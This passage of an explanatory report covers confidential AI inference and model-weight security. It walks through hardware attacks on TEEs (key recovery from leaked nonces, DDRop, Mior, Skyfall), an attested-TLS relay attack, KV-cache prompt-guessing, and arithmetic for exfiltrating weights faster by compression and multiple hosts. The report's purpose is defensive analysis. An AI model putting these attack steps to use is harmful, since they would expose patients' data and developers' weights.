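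A long random signing key looks safe from this, but the software that uses the key works through secret numbers in small pieces. For each signature it picks a secret one-time number k. Suppose it processes k four bits at a time, each time fetching one of 16 prepared values from a table. An attacker with a dictionary of those 16 ciphertexts can see which value the program fetched, and 64 fetches reveal all 256 bits of k. The private key d then follows from the signature, whose two published parts, r and s, satisfy

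s = (h + r·d) / k, and therefore d = (s·k − h) / r

Here h is the hash of the signed message, and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Everything on the right is public except k. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature to recover a key that Intel uses to vouch for a machine's attestation reports.

With that key, they could use an unprotected machine to sign a report describing any software. The key came from a fully updated machine that Intel's system still rated as trustworthy. If the hospital's software received such a report, it would find a valid signature, its own nonce and the expected measurement, so it would encrypt the letter to the attacker's public key. The researchers also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run AI workloads on an unprotected graphics processor and still pass the checks.

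The Hacker News reported at the time that there was no evidence anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. Keysight (2025), a maker of measuring equipment, and The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) give costs for several related attacks. DDR5 is the memory in current servers, and DDR4 is the previous generation.

| Attack | Equipment | Memory | What the board does | What the attacker gains |
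|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Reads traffic | Forged SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under $50 | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses | Reading and changing SGX memory; false attestations on SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Reads traffic | Signing keys from Intel and AMD machines; forged Intel attestations |
| DDRop (2026) | Under $200 | DDR5 | Discards writes | Reading and changing TDX memory; forged TDX attestations; interference with SEV-SNP |

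*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these, exploits a different gap, which is that the processor cannot check whether the contents of encrypted memory are current. The attack uses a board that makes the memory module drop chosen writes while the processor continues as if they had succeeded. The paper compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook without dates or page numbers. If someone stops a new line from being written, the old line remains and still makes sense to the reader.

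On TDX, the researchers used the board to drop writes to the tables that list which memory each virtual machine may use. Intel's trusted firmware blanks a new table before use. When the board dropped those writes, the table kept entries the attacker had left there, and the attacker's virtual machine could reach another customer's memory. The researchers read a victim's data, switched the victim into debugging mode, and overwrote the measurement used in attestation. They demonstrated reading data and enabling debugging only in TDX's default mode. The board runs at full memory speed, whereas earlier DDR5 setups had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

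Fixing one gap wouldn't fix the other. Encryption that varied with every write would make the dictionary useless, but an old ciphertext would still decrypt properly if nothing recorded which version was the latest. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers had stronger protection but could cover only 512 MB of memory. Intel dropped that protection in its server chips so that they could cover up to a terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption circuits in existing processors, so machines already in data centres will stay vulnerable until someone replaces them.

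### Who is left to trust

The chip makers responded to TEE.fail by pointing to their threat models, which already excluded such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel said that the research did not change its own earlier statement to the same effect. AMD does sometimes fix vulnerabilities that it considers out of scope. Its notice *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for one such attack, which also needed physical access.

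Excluding physical attacks from the threat model means that users must still trust whoever controls the building. A provider that owns its racks has the physical access and control of the host that these attacks need, so an attestation report offers only weak assurance against the provider's management. The report is still useful against a remote intruder or an administrator who has passwords but cannot enter the server room.

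The risk is somewhat lower if the inference provider rents machines from a large cloud company, because the provider's own staff can't reach the memory slots. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric access and six layers of physical controls at Google's data centres. These make it very hard for a stranger to attach a board, but they protect much less against the cloud company itself, or against a government that orders it to cooperate. The hospital is therefore trusting the cloud company instead of the inference provider, and the cloud company has more to lose.

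An ordinary attestation report, however, shows only that a chip is genuine, not whose building it is in. This matters because anyone can buy a server and attack it at home. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that the organisation running a machine sign a certificate for the processor's unique identifier. The customer's software then compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. A stolen signing key doesn't defeat the check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. In tests on Microsoft's and Google's clouds, the check took about five milliseconds. AMD has a similar scheme for cloud companies, and Intel has one for owners of its chips.

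The hospital could then accept only machines in one company's inventory instead of any genuine chip. Sakurai's threat model still excludes anyone with physical access to those machines, so an insider with a $200 board remains a danger.

### Attacks by the host's own software

A confidential virtual machine's main purpose is to keep the host's software out, so no chip maker can call an attack by that software out of scope. In November 2026, researchers published two such attacks, Mior and Skyfall, on AMD's SEV-SNP. Both require control of the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines on a server. The provider has that control, and so does an intruder who has taken over the host.

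*Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, describes an attack on a machine during start-up, when a security processor on the chip fills in a table recording who owns each page of memory. The team diverted some of those writes to a graphics card, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table was never set, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor could then rewrite the protections, turn on debugging for a confidential virtual machine and read or change its memory. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts.

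The team also copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless software. Mior therefore gives an attacker much of what TEE.fail does, without anyone opening the server. The attack requires control of both the hypervisor and the start-up firmware (the BIOS), but AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted. The team tested one current processor and thinks the two previous generations may be affected.

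Skyfall, an attack from ETH Zurich and Google, reads data without changing it. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, some of that machine's saved state stays in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. According to *SKYFALL*, the processor uses a short hash of an address to help find cached data, so an attacker can choose one of their own addresses with the same hash and briefly access the leftover state. The team recovered a disk-encryption key this way. They altered the victim's software to pause with the key exposed, but say that a known technique for stepping through a virtual machine would make this unnecessary in a real attack.

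AMD lists new firmware to address Mior and new microcode to address Skyfall, both dated 12 August. It planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. The server maker then has to release its own version, and the provider has to install it, which usually means restarting the machines. A hospital that buys protected inference should ask the provider when it finished installing the updates.

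A customer's software can refuse attestation reports from AMD machines with old firmware, because AMD derives one of the keys that sign those reports partly from the firmware version. Someone has to keep that rule up to date, and the chip makers' own security ratings of machines may lag. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, research from 2022 found that vulnerable Intel machines kept their trusted status months after the flaws became public.

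More flaws of this kind are likely. Two earlier attacks by some of the same researchers, Fabricked and RMPocalypse, corrupted the same ownership table in other ways. Unmitigated Risk argues that the cause is structural, because the industry put a technology designed to protect films and keys on one person's desktop into data centres shared by strangers. That explanation fits SGX well, but AMD's and Intel's newer designs were meant for the cloud from the start. Even so, their protected machines still share caches and memory wires with the host they are supposed to keep out.

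Mior's discoverers note that it gives an attacker nothing new against ordinary virtual machines, whose users already have to trust the host. A hospital whose isolation fails is therefore about as exposed as it would have been on a normal server. The harm is greater if the hospital trusted the isolation enough to send letters it would never have sent to a normal server, or to stop removing patients' names.

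### A genuine report from another machine

A valid attestation report is useful only if it describes the machine that will receive the data. Many services therefore combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. In this setup, called attested TLS, the server sends its report during or soon after connection setup. Researchers have found two ways for an attacker to pair a valid report with a connection to a different machine.

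In a diversion attack, an attacker who controls the network redirects the hospital's connection to their own machine. The attacker needs a stolen attestation key, but it can come from any machine in the world, according to *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body. Normally the server would also have to prove that it owns the provider's domain name. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examined two protocols, one of them Intel's, that send the attestation report in place of the usual certificate, so the customer can confirm what software is running but not whose server it is on. Both protocols allowed diversion. Stolen keys were hard to get before the interposer attacks and now cost about $1,000.

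In a relay attack, the report comes from the right machine, but the connection ends at the attacker's machine. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) analysed seven ways of binding a report to a connection during set-up, using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They found that none of the seven prevented relays. The methods included putting the customer's nonce in the report, putting the server's public key in it, and several combinations.

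To see why, suppose the attacker has obtained the temporary private key with which the genuine machine identifies itself in a connection. When a TLS connection starts, each side picks a secret number, x for the customer and y for the server. They exchange g^x and g^y, and both compute the shared secret g^(xy), from which they derive the encryption keys. The attacker steps in between:

1. The customer sends g^x and a nonce.
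2. The attacker passes the nonce to the genuine machine and gets back a fresh report with the right measurement and the right public key.
3. The attacker forwards the report to the customer with a value of their own, g^z, and signs the exchange with the stolen temporary key.

The customer and the attacker now share the secret g^(xz), and the letter goes to the attacker. Every item in the report is correct, but none depends on g^(xz). Sardar and colleagues conclude that the binding must include a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. They recommend requesting the report after the connection is established, when such a secret is available.

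The vulnerability scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity, and the draft compares this with 5.9 for Fabricked to argue that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of confidential computing. That comparison is a poor guide because TEE.fail has no score. The attacker also needs the temporary key, which should never leave the protected machine, although a software bug or a faulty random number generator could expose it. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects to headlines about a broken trust mechanism because the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential computing, but its reading seems fair for relay attacks, because a different protocol can prevent them.

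Some suppliers have changed their designs, including Privasys, which moved to attestation after set-up in early September 2026. At that time, Sardar and colleagues still listed Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's system as Private Processing for WhatsApp.

Other researchers have tried to keep attestation within the set-up. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) puts a hash of the server's own value, g^y, into the evidence, and attests only values that belong to a live connection on the protected machine, so the attacker's g^z would not qualify. Existing programs need no changes. But g^y is public, and Sardar and colleagues hold that only a shared secret is sufficient, so a cautious buyer would choose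 attestation after set-up for now.

### Mistakes inside and around the protected machine

In November 2026, an attacker read inference requests at Phala, whose inference service is entirely TEE-based. The chips worked as designed, but Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, a test setting that left the TEE unused, and that the attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE would not have protected even without the bypass.

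Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already warned that production traffic was passing through Phala software in such a mode. In August, Bednar (2026) had found, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, that a Phala-operated gateway was running a development version of dstack and assembling its program at start-up from stored files, so the measurement didn't identify exactly which code would run. In June, according to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), an attacker had used a flaw in the company's cloud interface to add a start-up script to some customers' confidential virtual machines. The script may have read their decrypted passwords and keys.

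Phala lost most of its traffic because of the November breach. OpenRouter had been sending it roughly 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and sent none after 11 November. According to Miller, Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed after the canary study.

NEAR AI's servers, by contrast, were using their TEEs when an attacker got in between 6 and 8 November. The company served models with SGLang, an open-source program. SGLang's administrative function for loading new weights can run code contained in the data it receives, so it is supposed to require a password. NEAR AI had never set one and relied on its own proxy to keep outsiders away from the function, but a bug in the proxy let a request through.

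The attacker could then run code inside one inference server and watch requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI says the attacker also downloaded account details of about 100 users, and chat histories and settings from 18 agents that were running outside any TEE. It found no sign of access to stored conversations in its Private Chat product. In its report, NEAR AI blames a vulnerability in SGLang, but by Miller's account, the missing password and faulty proxy in NEAR AI's own setup did as much to let the attacker in.

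Attestation couldn't have revealed the hole, because the measurement correctly identified the software that contained it. NEAR AI's configuration files were also public. Volunteers from teemoon, which makes an app for the service, had noticed in August that the administrative functions had no password, but they missed both the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. Publishing code gives both reviewers and attackers a chance to find such flaws.

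Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 issues that a paid audit found in Meta's system. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly before launch, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

Kang and others audited six TEE-based inference systems and found nine recurring classes of failure. In some cases, verification succeeded even though the server was running a different model from the one the customer had approved. In others, nobody checked the generation settings, which affect what the model writes, or there was no evidence that the main processor and the graphics processor had worked on the same request. A provider could exploit such gaps to run a cheaper model while showing customers a successful check. The hospital should therefore ask what a successful check establishes, including whether it confirms which model is running.

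### Proving what the enclosed program can do

Reviewers missed NEAR AI's flaw because a person can follow only some of the paths through a large program. Formal verification covers all of them. Someone writes down a property, such as "this program never writes a prompt to disk", and proves mathematically that it holds for every possible input. A computer then checks the proof. Kang and colleagues have built two formally verified systems under the name Confine.

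Verity is an inference service designed for verification. Its proofs establish that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it goes back through the encrypted channel of the customer who made the request. The first guarantee matters because servers reuse memory. If a bug made the server use intermediate results from one patient's letter when answering the next customer, part of that patient's record could appear in the answer. An ordinary check for memory errors might miss this because every memory access could be valid.

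Bastion proves that the compiled version of the unmodified program llama2.c cannot create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private channel. Because the proof covers the compiled version, nobody has to worry that a compiler or a dishonest employee has added something to the published source. The proof holds for any weights that fit the layout of Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023.

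The models are small. Verity covers Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters, while the largest open models have a trillion or more. Size is probably the lesser obstacle, because Bastion's proof doesn't depend on the parameters' values. Commercial serving software is harder to verify because it handles many customers at once, spreads a model over many graphics processors and changes often, and each change may require new proofs. A proof is also limited by its assumptions. A flawless program is still exposed if its server has an interposer attached, and a proof about the model server alone would not have covered NEAR AI's proxy.

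Companies that keep their source code secret need another way to reassure customers. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) suggests running the audit inside a TEE. The hardware signs a statement that source code with a certain hash passed certain automated tests, and a second signed statement links that source to the program the server is running. The customer learns the result without seeing the code. The prototype ran Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for common security mistakes, on Intel SGX. A pass from such a tool is much weaker than a proof. Because the statements depend on SGX, someone with a stolen signing key could forge them too.

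### What an observer learns without decrypting anything

Even when the hardware and software are sound, some information leaks through patterns of activity. TDXRay, published in 2026 by researchers from UC San Diego, CISPA and Google, reconstructed users' prompts word for word from encrypted TDX machines without breaking any encryption, as Unmitigated Risk recounts. The tokenizer, which splits a prompt into tokens, looks up each piece in a table, and the part of the table it accesses depends on the word. The host can't read the lookups, but it shares a cache with the protected machine and can detect which areas of memory are in use.

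The general remedy is to make the program access the same memory regardless of the text. If a table has 100,000 entries and the tokenizer reads all of them for each of 1,000 pieces of text, it makes 100 million reads instead of 1,000. A modern processor can do that in about a second, which is acceptable for a discharge letter but would be a heavy load for a busy service. Kang lists leakage through memory access among the problems that Verity addresses.

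People outside the data centre can also learn from encrypted traffic, because encryption hides what a message contains but hardly changes its length. Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it. If each piece travels in its own packet with 80 bytes of overhead, packets of 83, 87 and 82 bytes carry pieces of 3, 7 and 2 characters, and anyone on the network can list the lengths of all the pieces in a 300-piece summary. Somebody who has collected similar summaries could compare the sequences of lengths and guess the subject without seeing the text. Pauses between packets also hint at how long each step took.

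Padding every piece to 32 bytes would hide the individual lengths. For a summary of 300 pieces averaging four characters each, this adds 300 × 28 = 8,400 bytes, which is negligible. The number of packets would still reveal roughly how long the summary is, and the pauses would remain. A service could hide most of this by sending the finished summary in one block, padded to a standard size. The doctor would have to wait about ten seconds to see anything, but this matters little because the summary has to be read as a whole anyway. Users would mind the delay more in a live conversation.

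Other customers of the same provider pose a separate risk if they share a KV cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier prompts. When a new prompt begins with the same words as an earlier one, the server can reuse the stored results and start answering sooner. A customer can therefore test guesses about another's prompts by measuring how quickly the answer starts. Kang cites published research on prompts leaking this way.

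An attacker can guess cached text one item at a time, because the cache matches text from the beginning onwards. Suppose the attacker knows a patient's name and the hospital's template, in which the next three items each have 200 possible values. Guessing all three at once could take 200 × 200 × 200 = 8 million attempts. But a correct guess for the first item alone produces a faster answer, so the attacker can find the items in order, in at most 600 attempts. Real caches often store text in larger blocks, which makes guessing slower.

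A provider can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each customer. This loses some speed, because the provider has to process text that several customers have in common more than once. It can recover much of that speed by sharing only material that isn't secret, such as the developer's standard instructions. A machine dedicated to one customer, as in Cohere's Model Vault, avoids the problem. A hospital on a shared service can ask whether its cached prompts are ever reused for anyone else.

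## Entrusting model weights to an outside host

A model's developer often worries about its weights as the hospital worries about its letters, because both sit on somebody else's machines. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 NVIDIA graphics processors. sensemaker's *Anthropic's compute week* also lists a reported $1.8 billion deal with the network company Akamai, on top of existing arrangements with Amazon and Google. Some customers also want the model on machines they control, as a hospital might if it won't let patients' records leave the building.

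### Why stolen weights are worse than a stolen prompt

Anyone who copies a model's weights gains all of its capabilities and can keep them indefinitely. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains that the weights combine the results of expensive computation, data collection and research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these expenses and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computers to run it. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

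Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's safeguards. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained an Anthropic API key and could use several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, says that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, which would have been impossible if the contractors had copied the weights. The blog also notes that two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have identical weights. Fable 5 is public and has broader filters, while only invited organisations may use Mythos 5. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 too.

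RAND cites two leading models that have already leaked and could not be recalled: a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company confirmed in 2024. It treats one of the two as debatable.

### Five security levels

RAND's report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

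| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the SL5 attacker as resembling 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. The standard is a draft from a task force that includes engineers from the AI laboratories.

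Laboratories are well short of that. Anthropic protects its more dangerous models under its own ASL-3 standard, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to ai.rud.is, the standard covers cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop those attackers. The standard seems close to SL3, but with a significant gap, because it doesn't cover the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

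Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. New computing capacity keeps coming from companies whose security varies, and attackers improve faster than defenders as models become more capable. Developers are closing off legitimate ways to extract a model's abilities, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

The task force wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff thoroughly enough without government help. In an essay for IFP, RAND's authors propose a national effort to reach SL5. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to move some inference into isolated environments soon.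 The prototype mostly tested how much such security would reduce productivity, and did not include matching physical protection.

### What laboratories require of their hosts

Weights on a rented machine are at most as secure as the company that owns it. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka argues that Anthropic's commitment to withstand corporate espionage teams covers teams at the companies that host its weights. He thinks those companies could probably get the weights if they tried.

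Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that ASL-3 protections apply everywhere the company deploys models, including clouds. A commenter then asked whether this held even if top executives at Google, Microsoft or Amazon supported the theft. Clinton had already said that he could not discuss specific partnerships. His reply shows that Anthropic holds its hosts to the same standard as itself, but an outsider can't tell what a given host has to do or how Anthropic checks it. Since October, Anthropic's published goals have also covered the security of physical data centres and underlying platforms, because it is building data centres and using more bare-metal machines, which come without the host's virtualisation software.

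The SL5 draft is much more specific about what a host might eventually have to provide. The systems that can read the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building that meets standards based on those for US intelligence facilities. The racks would have radio shielding, nobody could bring in a wireless device, and only people with the highest clearance could enter unescorted. Traffic between sites on the wider network would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but the task force does not claim that any host has agreed to these measures.

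Some of the hardware doesn't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues want graphics processors that can deny the host access on their own, but NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a TEE in the main processor to do so. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 call for TEEs that resist physical attack, and the interposer attacks showed that current Intel and AMD TEEs do not.

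### Releasing the key to an approved machine

A developer can send encrypted weights anywhere and control who gets the key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how this works when a customer runs the model on its own infrastructure:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts them in the customer's storage.
2. It gives the key to a key broker, a program in a confidential virtual machine, along with a policy that names the approved software.
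3. The program that will run the model starts in a TEE on the customer's machine and sends the broker an attestation report.
4. If the report matches the policy, the broker sends the key, and the program decrypts the weights in protected memory.

If the customer changes the program, or starts it with different settings, it has the encrypted weights but no key.

An attestation report usually covers only what a machine loaded at start-up. Programs the machine starts later all share that report, so a customer could write one that requests the key and copies the weights. Confidential AI had to give each program its own identity to prevent this.

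The broker also becomes a trusted party, because anyone who can change its policy can approve a program that copies the weights. In a design by Anthropic, the broker is a key server that determines which environments to trust. The company is considering letting other parties check the approved code and run independent key servers.

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published an open standard for these arrangements in September 2026. Under its Weight Custody Manifest, the developer signs the conditions under which a machine may decrypt the weights, and the key broker checks a fresh attestation report against them before releasing the key. If the conditions change, the developer can withdraw access, which can prevent future key releases but can't recover weights that someone has already copied.

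The public demonstration proves less than the announcement might suggest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, found that the demonstration runs the broker and the model's side in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the test suite pass, but they test only the protocol's logic and skip the cryptographic verification of graphics processors. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. A developer would still have to test the machines it plans to use.

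OPAQUE acknowledges that even a perfect implementation could not tell a genuine signature from one made with a key an attacker extracted from a chip. A forged attestation report is especially damaging here because a developer that releases its key once may lose the whole model, while a hospital fooled by one loses only the letters it sends until somebody notices. A customer who owns the server also has the time and privacy to attach an interposer.

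### Fewer people with access

Inside the developer's own company, the simplest precaution is to give few people access. Suppose that one employee in a thousand would steal the weights given the chance. If 500 people can copy them, the chance that at least one is a thief is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

With 20 people it falls to 2%. RAND considers such reductions practical because most work with a model doesn't require reading the full weights. Researchers can use an interface that runs the model but doesn't let them copy it.

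Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve requests for access. If a theft requires two dishonest people, the chance that the group of 20 includes at least two is about 0.02%. This assumes that an honest colleague would spot a bad request. An approver who accepts everything to save time adds no protection, and neither does a second account that the same intruder has taken over.

Other measures make stolen passwords less useful. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says that only approved company devices can log in to systems containing weights, privileged accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks. Technical controls also stop anyone from writing the weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. The August report lists ten controls but, according to ai.rud.is, redacts caveats to six of them without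 identifying which six. None of these rules restricts an employee of the host with direct access to the machines.

### Slowing the weights on their way out

Weights are very large files, so a developer can protect them by limiting how much data may leave the servers. If a model has N parameters stored at b bits each, and an attacker can send out R bytes a day beyond normal traffic, the theft takes

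T = N × b / (8 × R) days

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up 1 terabyte. A thief who copies out 10 gigabytes a day would need 100 days to take them all, which gives the developer time to notice. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have up to a few trillion parameters. At the same rate, stealing a model with three trillion would take 300 days.

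An attacker can shorten the theft by compressing the weights. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the time to 50 days, though it usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. An attacker with access to several hosts can also take a different part of the model from each. With ten hosts and 10 gigabytes a day from each, the theft takes 10 days, or 5 with the compressed weights. The developer therefore has to account for all the copies when it sets its limits.

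The limit must also be close to normal traffic. Suppose a service sends out 2 billion tokens a day at about 4 bytes each, or 8 gigabytes. A daily cap of 18 gigabytes leaves an attacker 10 gigabytes a day. If the operator sets the cap at 100 gigabytes to avoid interruptions, the attacker has 92 gigabytes a day and can copy out the model in 11 days.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if an intruder controls the software and nobody detects the theft. To stay under the cap, a laboratory could keep data-heavy work inside the enclave and remove the model's intermediate reasoning before sending out an answer. Larger transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted disks. Relying on disks could make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites, because such training normally requires sites to exchange large amounts of data constantly.

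A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from copying the decrypted weights to a portable drive, which can hold a terabyte, and walking out with it. It also can't protect small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of the techniques behind a model can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

### The host's own risk

Confidential computing also prevents the host from inspecting what its customer is running. The program might attack the host's systems or other tenants, or do work the host has forbidden.

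The host can still set conditions before it lets the program start. NVIDIA suggests that the parties agree on signed software, expected measurements, permitted network connections and logging rules, and add a source-code review or an outside audit when the stakes are high. Attestation then lets the host, too, confirm that the program is the one both sides approved. The host can still disconnect the program or shut it down.

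For a hospital that runs a developer's secret model on its own server, the network rules probably matter most. The program needs to receive letters, return summaries to the doctors and contact the key broker. If the hospital blocks every other connection, a hidden function would have almost no way to send letters to the developer. Blocking those connections also makes it harder for an intruder to steal the weights, so the developer has little reason to object.

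A cloud company with thousands of customers can't negotiate with each of them like this, but it can learn something about their work from outside the encrypted memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists data that cloud companies already collect, such as chip-hours, power use and network traffic. Researchers have used signals like these to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work. Even a perfect classifier would reveal only that a customer is training a model, not what the model is for.

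Cloud companies can also verify their customers' identities, but a customer turned away by one company can go to another or split the work among several. Ansari discusses such checks mainly for customers who want large-scale computing power. Someone who had stolen a trillion-parameter model would need much less. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights fit in the memory of 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, and confidential mode would hide them from the cloud company.

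## Computing on encrypted or split data

With hardware isolation, the hospital still relies on the chip maker and on whoever controls the building. Cryptography can keep a letter secret without relying on either, because no single machine outside the hospital holds it in readable form. In secure multiparty computation (MPC), several companies each hold a piece of the data that is meaningless on its own, and they compute on the pieces together. In fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), one server computes on encrypted data and only the hospital has the key. Both methods currently make a language model run thousands of times slower.

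### Splitting a number

Computers store text as numbers, so it is enough to show how to protect a number. Suppose the hospital wants to split 42 among three companies. It works modulo 101, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. It picks two shares at random from 0 to 100, say 17 and 80, and chooses the third so that the total leaves the right remainder:

17 + 80 + 46 = 143 = 101 + 42

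If the first two companies pool their shares, they get 17 + 80 = 97, but the missing share could be any number from 0 to 100. If it is 46, the secret is 42, and if it is 11, the secret is 7. Each possible secret fits exactly one missing share, and all are equally likely, so the two companies have learned nothing about the secret. The same is true of any other pair, and faster computers would not help them.

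The companies can add two secrets without communicating. Suppose the hospital also splits 30 into 50, 61 and 20. Each company adds the two shares it holds, which gives 67, 40 and 66. These sum to 173, or 72 modulo 101, which is 42 + 30. Each company can also multiply its share by a public number without communicating with the others.

### Multiplying two secrets

To multiply two secrets, the companies have to cooperate. The usual method, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses a triple prepared in advance: two random numbers and their product, all split into shares. Suppose the companies hold shares of the secrets 5 and 7 and of the triple 3, 4 and 12. They subtract their shares and reveal only the two differences, 5 − 3 = 2 and 7 − 4 = 3. Since 5 is 3 + 2 and 7 is 4 + 3, the product is

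5 × 7 = (3 + 2) × (4 + 3) = 12 + 2·4 + 3·3 + 2·3 = 35

The triple stays secret, but the differences 2 and 3 are now public. Each company can therefore work out its share of the answer by adding its own shares and multiplying them by public numbers:

| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 3 | 20 | 50 | 34 | 3 |
| Share of 4 | 60 | 15 | 30 | 4 |
| Share of 12 | 90 | 8 | 15 | 12 |
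| Share of 12, plus 2 × share of 4, plus 3 × share of 3 | 68 | 87 | 76 | 29 |
| The same after company A adds 2 × 3 | 74 | 87 | 76 | 35 |

The public differences reveal nothing about 5 and 7, because the numbers subtracted from them were random. But each random number can be used safely only once. If the companies later used the same 3 to hide a 9, they would reveal 9 − 3 = 6, and everyone could see that the new secret is 4 larger than the old one. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) avoids this by generating a fresh mask for every number in the calculation, so a large model needs an enormous supply of prepared material. The companies can produce it themselves with further cryptography, or a helper can produce it, provided the helper doesn't collude with any of them.

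Each multiplication also takes a round of messages. The companies can handle many independent multiplications in one round, but a multiplication that needs the result of an earlier one has to wait. The number of rounds therefore equals the length of the longest chain of dependent multiplications (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025, *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*). With a chain of 10,000, the companies would wait 500 seconds if a round took 50 milliseconds, as it might between distant cities, but only one second if it took 0.1 milliseconds.

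This gives operators a reason to put all the machines in one data centre, where a single malicious employee could read every share from memory. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues propose placing the machines close together but under the control of separate organisations. They also rewrote two common MPC programs for very fast local links, making one about 4.5 times faster and the other about ten times faster.

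Adding companies makes collusion harder but slows the computation. In *Federated Inference* (2026), small neural networks took under a second to run with two parties and several seconds with five, even with no network delay.

### Hiding a message in noise

FHE needs no messages between the start and the end of a computation. A toy version, with numbers far too small to be secure, shows how it works. The hospital's secret key is 1001. To encrypt a digit, it takes a random multiple of the key and adds the digit and some noise, which here is a small random multiple of 10:

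3 becomes 52 × 1001 + 20 + 3 = 52,075

2 becomes 37 × 1001 + 30 + 2 = 37,069

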